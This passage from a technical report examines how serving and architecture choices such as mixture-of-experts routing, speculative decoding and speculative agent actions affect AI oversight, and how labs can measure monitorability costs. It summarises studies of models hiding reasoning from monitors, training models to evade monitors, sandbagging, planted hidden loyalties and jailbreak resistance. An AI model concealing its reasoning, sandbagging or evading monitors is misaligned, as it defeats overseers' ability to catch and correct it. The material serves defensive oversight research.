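Other teams have since adopted the technique for agents. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that records the chosen experts, the tokens and their probabilities throughout multi-turn sessions. *T1* (2026) uses the technique to train agents that work in a computer terminal. Its team had to write their own code to capture the choices, line them up across turns and handle failures, so the record takes some work to maintain.

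The storage is affordable for selected sessions. In a model with 60 MoE layers and 8 experts per token, one byte is enough to identify each expert if a layer has no more than 256. The log then takes up

60 × 8 × 1 = 480 bytes per token,

compared with about 4 bytes for the text itself. A session of a million tokens would need 480 MB for the routing log and 4 MB for the text. Miles uses four bytes for each choice, which would bring the log to 1.9 GB, but a developer could easily shrink it for storage. The KV cache in the earlier 80-layer example takes up nearly 700 times as much space per token as the compact routing log.

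Keeping these logs for every customer would be harder, because a provider that processes a trillion tokens a day would add 480 TB of logs a day. It could log only agents with access to sensitive systems, or delete the logs after a few months unless someone reports an incident. An investigator without a log can still recompute the routing from the text, and Ma's comparison suggests that about 90% of the routers would choose the same experts again.

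Even a perfect routing log doesn't make replay exact, because it fixes only which experts run. The replaying software still recalculates the weight given to each expert's output, using its own slightly different router scores. The remaining error is about as large as a dense model's. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that forcing the choice of experts may also bias training, but this doesn't matter to an investigator, who isn't updating the model.

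### Whether experts are harder to read

The most obvious difficulty for white-box methods is the number of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, with 128 in each of its 48 layers. Each expert processes about 6% of tokens, so training a probe inside one would require about 16 times as much text to collect the same number of examples as for a layer that processes every token. A rounding error could also send an important token to an expert that nobody had studied.

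Both problems largely disappear if researchers read the layer's output, which is the sum of the experts' results. Zhuo and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features, each ideally standing for one concept. One dictionary of about a million features covered all 128 experts in a layer.

Probes also work reasonably well on MoE models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and measured an error on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In dense models, the error fell steadily with size. The MoE models came out between dense models with the same number of active parameters and dense models with the same total:

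| Model | Total and active parameters | Dense model of the active size (predicted) | MoE model (measured) | Dense model of the total size (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 4 billion | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.056 |

Interpolating between the predictions suggests that the two MoE models are about as easy to probe as dense models with 13 and 15 billion parameters. A developer that switches from a dense model to an MoE model that takes the same compute to run may therefore get better probes, while one that keeps the total number of parameters the same would get worse ones. This was a small part of the study. It covered only one task and used a million labelled examples, which a safety team would rarely have.

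It is much less clear whether people can tell what an individual expert does. Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped features with similar meanings. An expert with only one speciality would have all 20 features in one group. In both models tested, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for random features. One expert responded to both programming commands and "spices and herbs".

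Load balancing may be partly responsible. Text in a small training batch often covers only a few topics, so the router has to split each topic among the experts to use them all equally. Unrelated topics can also share an expert without much interference because they rarely appear together.

Lasy and colleagues then had an AI model write a description of each expert, and had a second model use the description to judge which passages would activate that expert. They measured the judgments by F1, which combines the share of the expert's passages that the judge finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and 0.60 for the smaller OLMoE. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26, so the descriptions are informative but miss a lot.

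Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic. They tested 12 models to see how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE's neurons did better than those in a dense model from the same family that had seven times as many active parameters.

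Part of this advantage could come from how the test works. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer in a dense model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 chances of a high score by luck. The router had also sorted the tokens before each expert received them.

Herbst and colleagues wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues retested the method, the labels scored an F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The original test used passages that activated an expert very strongly, and half the passages were positive, so calling every passage positive would have scored 0.67. The retest used more typical passages, of which 15% were positive. The labels therefore seem to describe what an expert does when it is most active,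 but not everything it does.

Zhuo and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a feature and asking which experts produced it. Each expert's share can be calculated exactly because the layer's output is a sum of the experts' contributions. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, even though the router's top-ranked expert got only 23% of the weight. For 62% of features, exactly one expert typically supplied at least a fifth of the activation. They found one expert mainly for Java and another for the code behind web pages.

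These results are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues, because a feature can come mostly from one expert while that expert produces thousands of others. The figures for layer 30 work out to roughly 9,000 features per expert. An overseer who finds a worrying feature can often trace it to one or two experts, but learns much less from seeing that a particular expert was active.

This limits the use of routing logs as evidence of what a model was processing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that expert overlap between different models was about 60% whether they answered the same question or completely different ones. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites other work in which routing matched human subject areas only weakly. The router's choice is also a simple function of the token's vector, so a routing log gives no new information to an overseer who has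 the activations. The log could still help an overseer without them in special cases. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which disabling a few experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off, so a log might show whether those experts had run.

Developers could design routing to be easier to read. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) presents a model with very simple experts, but only 15% of them specialise in a single concept, such as time or money. Most of the evidence for and against readable routing also comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

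On present evidence, routing is a weak reason to expect worse white-box oversight. It is a stronger reason to plan for replay.

### When replay has to be exact

Exact replay is most useful when someone may have altered a record. Suppose a provider changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City" in the answer about Feynman. Both are plausible outputs of the same model, so a statistical check would accept either. Showing that the model had written "Queens, New York" would require an exact replay, which is possible only if the original server also used an exactly repeatable mode. Engineers looking for a fault in the serving software also need exact repetition, because otherwise they can't tell the fault from ordinary rounding.

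Most other oversight tasks need only statistical agreement, which means that repeated runs behave similarly on average:

| Task | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring how often a model passes a test or misbehaves | Enough runs for a stable average |
| Testing whether an instruction caused an action | Many runs with the instruction and many without it |
| Reading activations at a recorded step | The recorded tokens and, ideally, the recorded experts |
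| Checking that a provider ran the stated model | Token probabilities close to the expected ones |

Evaluators risk relying on too few runs. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which the best and worst scores from repeated runs of hosted models differed by up to 70%, even though the settings should have made the runs identical.

Testing what caused an action would take many runs, even on a repeatable server. Changing one instruction also changes the arithmetic that follows, so a single pair of runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the instruction's meaning. If an agent deletes files in 30 of 100 runs with the original instruction and 10 of 100 with a different one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. That is fairly strong evidence that the instruction matters, although no run exactly reproduces the incident.

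Rare behaviour is harder to study this way. If an agent does something once in 10,000 runs, an investigator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Starting each run from the recorded text just before the action could greatly reduce that number, because the unlikely steps that led to it would already be in the model's context. This requires a complete transcript but not a server that reproduces outputs exactly.

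## Speculative decoding and whether equal outputs mean equal evidence

Speculative decoding is a good test of whether a change to the serving software can affect oversight while leaving the model's outputs unchanged, because its output provably follows the same probabilities as the main model's. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method at Google. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) presented much the same algorithm at DeepMind a few months later. The main serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, now offer it.

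The method saves time because much of each pass through a large model is spent reading its weights from memory, so checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one. Leviathan's team made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster, and the DeepMind team reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

Let p(x) be the main model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The draft model picks x using q, and the system keeps it with probability

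min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If the system rejects x, it draws a replacement with probability

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σᵧ max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

When a drafted token fails the main model's check, speculative decoding replaces it and discards any later drafts, because they continued from the rejected token. If every draft passes, the same run supplies one extra token. A run that checks five drafts therefore yields between one and six tokens.

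Token x can reach the output in two ways. The draft model can propose it and the system accept it, which has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate α. Or the system can reject a draft and pick x as the replacement. Rejection has probability 1 − α, which equals the sum in the denominator of r, so this route contributes max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two routes together give

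min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

Here is an example with three tokens:

| Token | Main model | Draft model | Accepted draft | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes the second token more often than the main model would, so the system rejects 40% of those proposals. Only the first token is more likely under the main model than under the draft model, so every replacement is the first token. If the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8, a run with five drafted tokens would yield 3.69 tokens on average.

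The proof holds for any draft model, including a malicious one. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and compared it with an ordinary one. The software always chose the most probable token, and all 4,006 outputs were the same with either draft model. Outputs from speculative decoding matched those of the main model running alone in 90.66% of 2,859 cases, and Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. Only ten of the 267 differences changed how a safety classifier scored the answer. The main models had at most three billion parameters, and the comparisons for any one pair of models could have missed an effect smaller than about seven percentage points.

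### What can change when the outputs don't

Speculative decoding makes it harder to replay an output from a saved random seed. Suppose the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, with each stretch's length equal to the token's probability, and then draws the number 0.45. The main model alone would pick the first token, whose stretch runs from 0 to 0.6. For the draft model, 0.45 falls in the second token's stretch, which runs from 0.4 to 0.9, so it would propose that token, and the system would keep it 60% of the time. The same seed can therefore produce different text, even though the overall probabilities are the same. An investigator needs the draft model and its settings, as well as the main model, to replay the output exactly.

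*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) removes this dependence. Both models use the same random number uᵢ for each token i, and each model picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ) divided by the probability it gives that token. The system keeps a drafted token only if the main model picks the same one, so the output depends only on the seed and the main model. By the paper's formula, the acceptance rate in the three-token example falls only from 80% to 78.3%.

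Speculative decoding can leak information about users because a correct guess puts more tokens into one network packet, and encryption doesn't hide a packet's size. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to work out which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Against a vLLM server, they were right 77.6% of the time at a low temperature and 24% at a higher one, compared with 2% for random guessing. Padding every packet to a fixed size nearly stops the attack but makes the payload 230 times as large. The leak is a privacy problem, but it doesn't reduce the evidence available to an overseer.

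Speculative decoding also produces tokens in blocks, which affects when a monitor that reads the main model's activations can intervene. If the monitor checks each block before the server releases it, it can still stop everything it could have stopped without speculative decoding. If it checks afterwards, a few extra tokens may get out. That could matter in a chat, but an agent's harness can't run a tool call until the whole call has arrived. The monitor should also ignore activations from rejected drafts, or it may raise an alarm about text that never appeared. These points follow from the algorithm, not from tests on working servers.

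Operators normally have no reason to log rejected draft tokens. With five draft tokens per run and an acceptance rate of 0.8, generating a million tokens of output would leave about 630,000 discarded tokens, or roughly 2.5 MB of text. An overseer loses almost nothing without them, because they are another model's guesses and the main model's later text doesn't build on them.

Exact speculative decoding therefore gives overseers nearly the same evidence as ordinary decoding, provided the developer keeps the draft model and runs its monitors before releasing each block.

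### Faster methods that change the output

Operators can gain more speed by accepting drafts that the exact rule would reject. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by adding a tolerance to the acceptance test when the main model is uncertain. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system in the three-token example would keep the second token 80% of the time instead of 60%. The output probabilities would become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, halfway between the two models' probabilities.

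Cascades go further by leaving some tokens to a model that needs less compute and using the main model only when needed. In *VIA-SD* (2026), a slimmed-down version of the main model checks the drafts first, so the output becomes a mixture of three models' probabilities.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured what six relaxed methods, including a cascade, do to safety. They report how much of the main model's advantage over the draft model each method keeps. Converted back into ordinary scores, their averages for Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model are:

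| Test | Main model alone | Exact method | Relaxed methods | Draft model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 89.5% | 90.8% | 74.2% | 19.5% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 82.0% | 75.3% | 58.3% | 3.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85.4% | 83.0% | 79.6% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 50.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. Compared with the exact method, the relaxed methods lost about 17 points on each attack test but only about three on programming and maths. The draft model is especially weak against attacks, which explains part of the difference. But the loss was still about three times as large on the attack tests when measured as a share of the gap between the draft and target models' scores.

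The exact method also scored almost seven points below the main model on prompt injection, although their outputs should be nearly the same. Differences of that size may therefore be noise, especially with only 200 examples per attack test. The relaxed averages also include very permissive settings that a careful operator might avoid. Still, Llama models showed the same pattern. The relaxed methods also added little speed. On GSM8K, they made Qwen 1.82 times as fast on average, compared with 1.81 times for the exact method.

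The first few tokens seem to matter most, because they often determine whether the model refuses or complies. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied stricter checks at the start of an answer and relaxed them later. This cut the success rate of attacks by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speedup. An operator who tested only programming and maths would have seen little reason to add these checks.

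Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Kadadekar notes that it can change a model's refusals, truthfulness and bias even when its quality scores stay about the same. Quantising only the draft model changed none of Kadadekar's 4,006 outputs, because the unchanged main model still checked every token.

Early exit ends a forward pass at an intermediate layer once the next token seems clear. Leviathan and colleagues point out that such adaptive methods usually require retraining and don't keep outputs identical. Early exit also removes evidence, since a probe trained on layer 60 has no activations to read if the pass ends at layer 40. For all these methods, developers need to run their safety tests on the system as they will serve it, with the same acceptance rule and precision.

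### Agents that act on a guess

Developers have extended the same idea from tokens to actions. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a faster model predicts an agent's next action, and the system runs it while the main model is still deciding. The system keeps the result if the main model chooses the same action and otherwise discards it. Predictions were correct up to 55% of the time, which reduced waiting by up to 20%. At 55% accuracy, an agent that takes 1,000 steps with one guess per step would run about 450 actions that its main model never chose.

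Discarding a guessed token or database lookup is harmless, but an action such as sending an email has already had an effect by the time it is discarded. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) assumes that guessed calls leave the outside world unchanged, and tells operators to separate safe calls from those that change something. *AOSpec* (2026) allows some calls with side effects, but runs them in a sandbox that can undo changes to files and processes. It never guesses at actions whose effects it can't isolate.

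Even a lookup can have consequences. A web search sends its search terms to another company, and opening a medical record may count as access under privacy rules even if the agent never sees the result. Suppose the harness opens customer 57's record because it predicts that the agent will request it, but the agent requests something else. The access then appears in the database's log but not in the agent's transcript, so an investigator might suspect the agent of hiding it. The action log should therefore include discarded calls, along with which model predicted each one and what happened to the result.

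Some designs also make it unclear which component chose an action that the system kept. In *Aegis* (2025), when a shopping agent asks for a customer's profile, the software also fetches and returns the customer's orders, which the agent never requested. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets a weak model carry out whole stretches of reading and searching, and calls a strong model only before an action that changes something. The strong model judges whether the progress so far is valid, not whether it would have taken the same steps. An investigator who assumed that the strong model had chosen every step would be wrong about most of the searches, and might not check what the weak model had failed to look for.

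### Checking which model a provider ran

Safety results for one model don't apply if a provider quietly serves another, or serves the same model with a looser acceptance rule. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs that didn't statistically match those of the official weights.

Customers who see only text can test for model substitution by comparing many answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked two such methods on cases with known answers. LLMmap raised false alarms in 3% of cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing, which compares the distributions of outputs, raised false alarms in 4.67% of cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. Exact speculative decoding shouldn't affect either method, since it preserves the output distribution.

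Outsiders who have the weights can do better with activation fingerprints. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. The fingerprints for a million tokens take up about 8 MB, roughly twice the size of the text. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass and compares the values. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 serious mismatches out of 128, below the limit of 38. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, though it separated 8-bit from 16-bit precision only narrowly.

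TOPLOC can't detect a provider that skips the checking step in speculative decoding. The provider could write the whole answer with the draft model, then run it through the main model once to record genuine fingerprints. This would still save money, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. The fingerprints show that the main model processed the text, but not that it would have written the same text. For the same reason, they can't distinguish exact speculative decoding from a relaxed version.

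*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, so both should pick the same token at almost every step. When they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. In batches of 300 tokens, output from a model quantised to 4 bits scored worse than honest output more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes, such as 8-bit storage of the KV cache, took thousands of tokens to detect. On one mixture-of-experts model, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different kinds of hardware.

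Standard speculative decoding would interfere with this test, because the tokens would no longer depend only on the seed and the main model. An honest provider would probably look as if it had used the wrong seed, an error that DiFR detects almost perfectly within 100 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token. The verifier would then run both models and check each choice, which should also expose a relaxed acceptance rule. They haven't tested this. The shared random numbers that Daliri and colleagues use look simpler, since the main model would again pick the token that the verifier expects.

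Outsiders can already check services that offer open models, because sampling at temperature zero needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two were close to what they advertised and three diverged more, although two of those three used an older prompt format that probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by behaving well only at temperature zero.

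Outsiders cannot run any of these weight-based checks when the weights are secret, as they are for most leading commercial models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers cryptographic proofs instead. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, but producing one for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. The system also excludes standard speculative decoding and requires sampling with shared random numbers.

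By default, Song's proofs are guaranteed to catch a provider only if at least half the tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering that threshold to 10% would make generating the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a provider could relax the rule without guaranteed detection for only the first few tokens of a long answer, where Zhang and colleagues found the greatest harm to safety.

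## How a lab can estimate the oversight cost before adopting a design

The oversight cost of a design change is the evidence that the change removes, plus the resources needed to recover that evidence by other means. Before adopting a new architecture, memory system or serving method, a lab can measure how much evidence it would lose, and some of that work doesn't require a finished model.

The idea goes back to the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.), which asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, a developer might reconsider an architecture without monitorable reasoning, and explain its decision in the system card if it used one anyway. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might return to an earlier saved version of the model. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability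 in exchange for a much better aligned model. The paper didn't explain how to calculate this tradeoff, and said it was unclear how much monitorability a given use requires.

To calculate it, a lab first has to choose an oversight task and a measure of success, M, such as the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches. Then

loss = M(old design) − M(new design),

and the recovery price is the smallest extra expense that brings M back to its old level. A lab should work these out separately for monitoring, auditing and incident investigation, because a design can leave one unharmed and ruin another. If no expense would recover the evidence, the lab should report that instead of a price.

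M also depends on what the overseer can see. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors caught a larger share of hidden side tasks when they had access to reasoning traces. The increase was over 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. A lab that tests with raw reasoning but gives outsiders summaries will therefore learn little about what outsiders can detect.

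### Equal capability or equal cost

Suppose the old design solves 70% of a set of coding tasks at $1 per task, and a monitor catches 90% of its misbehaviour. The new design also solves 70%, at 80 cents per task, but the monitor catches only 72% of its misbehaviour. At equal capability, the new design lowers the monitor's catch rate by 18 percentage points.

The lab might instead spend the full dollar and let the new model reason for longer. It might then solve 73% of the tasks, and the monitor might catch 78% because it has more text to read. At equal cost, the loss is 12 points.

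The equal-capability figure measures how the design changes the evidence when the model is no more capable than before. The equal-cost figure measures that change when the lab spends its savings on more reasoning. The loss of evidence looks smaller in the equal-cost figure, but the model is also more capable and might do more harm when it misbehaves. A lab should calculate both figures and base its decision on the one that matches how it will run the model.

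OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the *Monitoring Monitorability* paper, reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It uses the term "monitorability tax" in one passage for the extra computing the smaller model needs, and in another for the small loss of capability compared with spending the same computing on the larger model, so the two are easy to confuse.

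### On paper, before training

The easiest test is to list every place in the design where information passes from one step, session or agent to the next. For each one, the lab asks whether the information is text, who saves it and for how long, and whether anyone could rebuild it later. The answers give the design's opaque serial depth and show whether it has a memory that people can't read.

The lab can estimate log coverage in the same way, as the share of an agent's operations that will leave a record outside the model's control. If a script makes 212 tool calls but produces only one log entry, the lab can see the gap from a diagram of the design. Monitorability tests wouldn't reveal it, because the lab running them has its own complete records.

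A comment on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that labs will overestimate safety if they rely on monitorability tests without considering the architecture. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) This is plausible because a test covers only the behaviour its designers thought of, while an architecture limits what the model could do in any situation. A lab could also underestimate safety by considering only the architecture. DiffusionGemma's architecture looked opaque, but monitors did about as well on it as on an ordinary model.

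### On small prototypes

A lab can use a prototype to test whether a design improves unwritten reasoning more than it improves the model overall. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing the two gains with the historical trend. Suppose that, in past models, a 10-point rise in the overall score on a capability index came with an 8-point rise in the score without written reasoning. A new design that raises the overall score by 5 points should then raise the score without written reasoning by about 4. If the latter rises by 12 instead, the extra 8 points are a warning that the design favours hidden reasoning.

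Time horizons give a more intuitive scale. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that without writing any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that this time was doubling every nine months. A design that doubled it without otherwise improving the model would add as much unwritten reasoning ability as nine months of progress at that rate. The human times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them.

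*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that these measurements can err in both directions. They come out too high if the model works through the problem in its answer after the tester has switched off its reasoning. They come out too low if the model deliberately underperforms, or if the test doesn't let it use meaningless filler text, which can give it room for extra computation. An error that affects both designs equally mostly cancels out in a comparison. But a looped model might gain less from filler than an ordinary one, so the lab should test both designs with and without it.

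Prototypes can also show whether a model's internal activations will contain information that white-box methods can use. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether a probe in a model's middle layers could judge the quality of each token choice better than the model's own confidence could. In Pythia, a family of models built for controlled comparisons, the probe's advantage persisted through training in some configurations and disappeared in others. A lab could run the same test on a prototype of each candidate design before training a large model.

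### OpenAI's test suite

For a trained model, the most developed tool is the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

| Type | What the tester does | What the monitor must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint | Whether that change influenced the answer |
| Process | Chooses problems that have only a few possible solution methods | Which steps the model took |
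| Outcome-property | Chooses tasks where a reliable check exists, for example for cheating on a coding test | Whether the output has that property |

OpenAI used the suite on a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared them at equal capability. A lab could compare an old and a new design in the same way.

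The suite's g-mean² score multiplies the true positive rate (misbehaviour caught) by the true negative rate (good behaviour left unflagged). In intervention tests, the true positive rate is hard to measure because nobody knows which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint accounts for 60 of every 80 such answers, or 75%, so a good monitor should flag at least 75% of them. A monitor that flags only 60% receives a true positive rate of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

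That figure is the best case. Of 100 hinted answers, about 75 were due to the hint, and the model would have given the other 25 anyway. The score is right only if all 60 flags fell on the 75. If 25 of the flags fell on the other answers, the monitor caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore reports a lower bound next to the usual score, and warns that a higher score doesn't prove that a monitor has become better at detecting causes. A lab comparing two designs should check that its conclusion holds for both figures.

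Guan and colleagues released most of the suite in April 2026, leaving out tests that rely on private or restricted data. The code shows how to calculate the score but uses mock model outputs, so another lab would have to connect its own models and monitors.

They also fixed an error that could easily mislead a lab. The suite ignores questions on which the hint shows no positive effect. But a hint with no real effect will still look helpful on about half the questions by chance, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. During one of OpenAI's training runs, the score on a sandbagging test seemed to fall for this reason.

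Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the 30 runs with the hint, and 60% of the 30 runs without it, to decide whether the hint has a clear effect. They calculate the score from the remaining runs. With this change, too few questions qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, so the suite produced no score instead of a false decline.

The number of cases matters in the other types of test too. OpenAI's plots include any result with at least three cases of the behaviour, but three cases are far too few to compare designs. With 100 cases per design, a difference between 90% and 72% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true loss is probably between 7 and 29 points. With 20 cases per design, the same difference would be compatible with no loss.

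### Stress tests

A model that reveals its reasoning by default may be able to hide it when there is an incentive to, and a lab can use a stress test to try to bring out that ability. Redwood Research proposes giving a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, then checking whether it can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. The tests become more demanding as the lab moves from simply telling the model to avoid detection, to giving it better instructions, to training it to evade the monitor.

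The test includes training because a model might pretend to be bad at hiding things. The result still isn't conclusive, because it depends on how much training the tester uses. Schulz notes that enough reinforcement learning can teach current models to evade a monitor completely. To compare two designs, a lab can train both the same amount and see which learns to evade the monitor first.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) shows why the ordinary tests aren't enough. The researchers used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance whose number of loops can be changed without retraining. They included the correct answer with each question, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it. Under ordinary instructions, the scores barely changed as the number of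 loops rose from four to eight. When the researchers told the smaller model to conceal the guess, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but didn't consistently decline on health and safety questions.

Changes in accuracy don't seem to explain the results, since they barely correlated with changes in monitorability. But the logic set had only 50 questions, and Ouro normally runs four loops. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms.

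Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The comparison did not control for capability or compute, and the models also differed in their training data. Varying the number of loops in one model gives clearer evidence about looping, but only for that model family.

### Auditing games and old probes

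In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with a hidden behaviour such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when another model generated a wide variety of prompts for it.

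A lab could plant the same behaviours in its old and new designs and compare how often the same investigator finds them. It would need to plant them in several ways, because the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on examples of it.

The study also indicates how hard it is to recover lost oversight with other tools. Some tools produced useful clues when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the investigator, which ignored the clues, couldn't separate them from noise or drew the wrong conclusion. One method, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. A lab that plans to replace readable reasoning with white-box tools should therefore measure whether auditors find more flaws with them.

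People are slower and more expensive than AI investigators, so games with human teams are small. In a practice round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models on eight tasks, or one hour per model per task. Two of the models were sandbagging. A game with so few models can reveal a serious blind spot but can't measure a small difference between designs.

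The lab should also test its existing probes, because a change to the model can make them unreliable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) scored probes on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Storing one model's numbers at lower precision changed the average scores by less than half a point, while fine-tuning another model to refuse harmful requests lowered standard probes' scores by roughly 8–10 points. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covered 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update, and found that a lab can partly predict the damage before testing the updated model.

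Those updates kept the architecture the same. If a new design changes the size or number of layers, old probes may not run on it at all. Recovery then includes retraining the probes and, if the old examples no longer suit the new model, collecting new ones.

### In staged deployment

Some losses of oversight appear only under real traffic, so a lab can first give the new design to its own staff or a small share of customers and track three figures.

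The replay rate is the share of sampled sessions that the lab can rerun from its saved records with matching results. The lab has to decide in advance whether a match means identical text or similar behaviour over many runs, because mixture-of-experts models often fail to reproduce identical text for harmless reasons.

Log completeness is the share of operations in an independent record, such as a database's own log, that also appear in the agent's log. If the database shows 10,000 changes and the agent's log shows 9,200 of them, completeness is 92%. The missing 800 changes may matter more than their number suggests if most come from long or unusual sessions. According to the GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from the UK institute's long simulated cyberattacks.

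The third figure is the time an investigator needs to explain a known fault. The lab plants a fault, such as a rule missing from a summary, and gives the records to investigators who didn't build the system. Suppose five investigators take 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8 hours with the old design. With the new one, three take 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two give up after 20 hours. The median rises from 3 hours to 9. An average of the successful attempts would leave out the two failures, which are the most important result.

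### A worked decision

The design from the earlier example cuts serving cost by 20% at equal capability, but it lowers the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.72. The true negative rate stays at 0.95, so the score falls from 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 to 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684.

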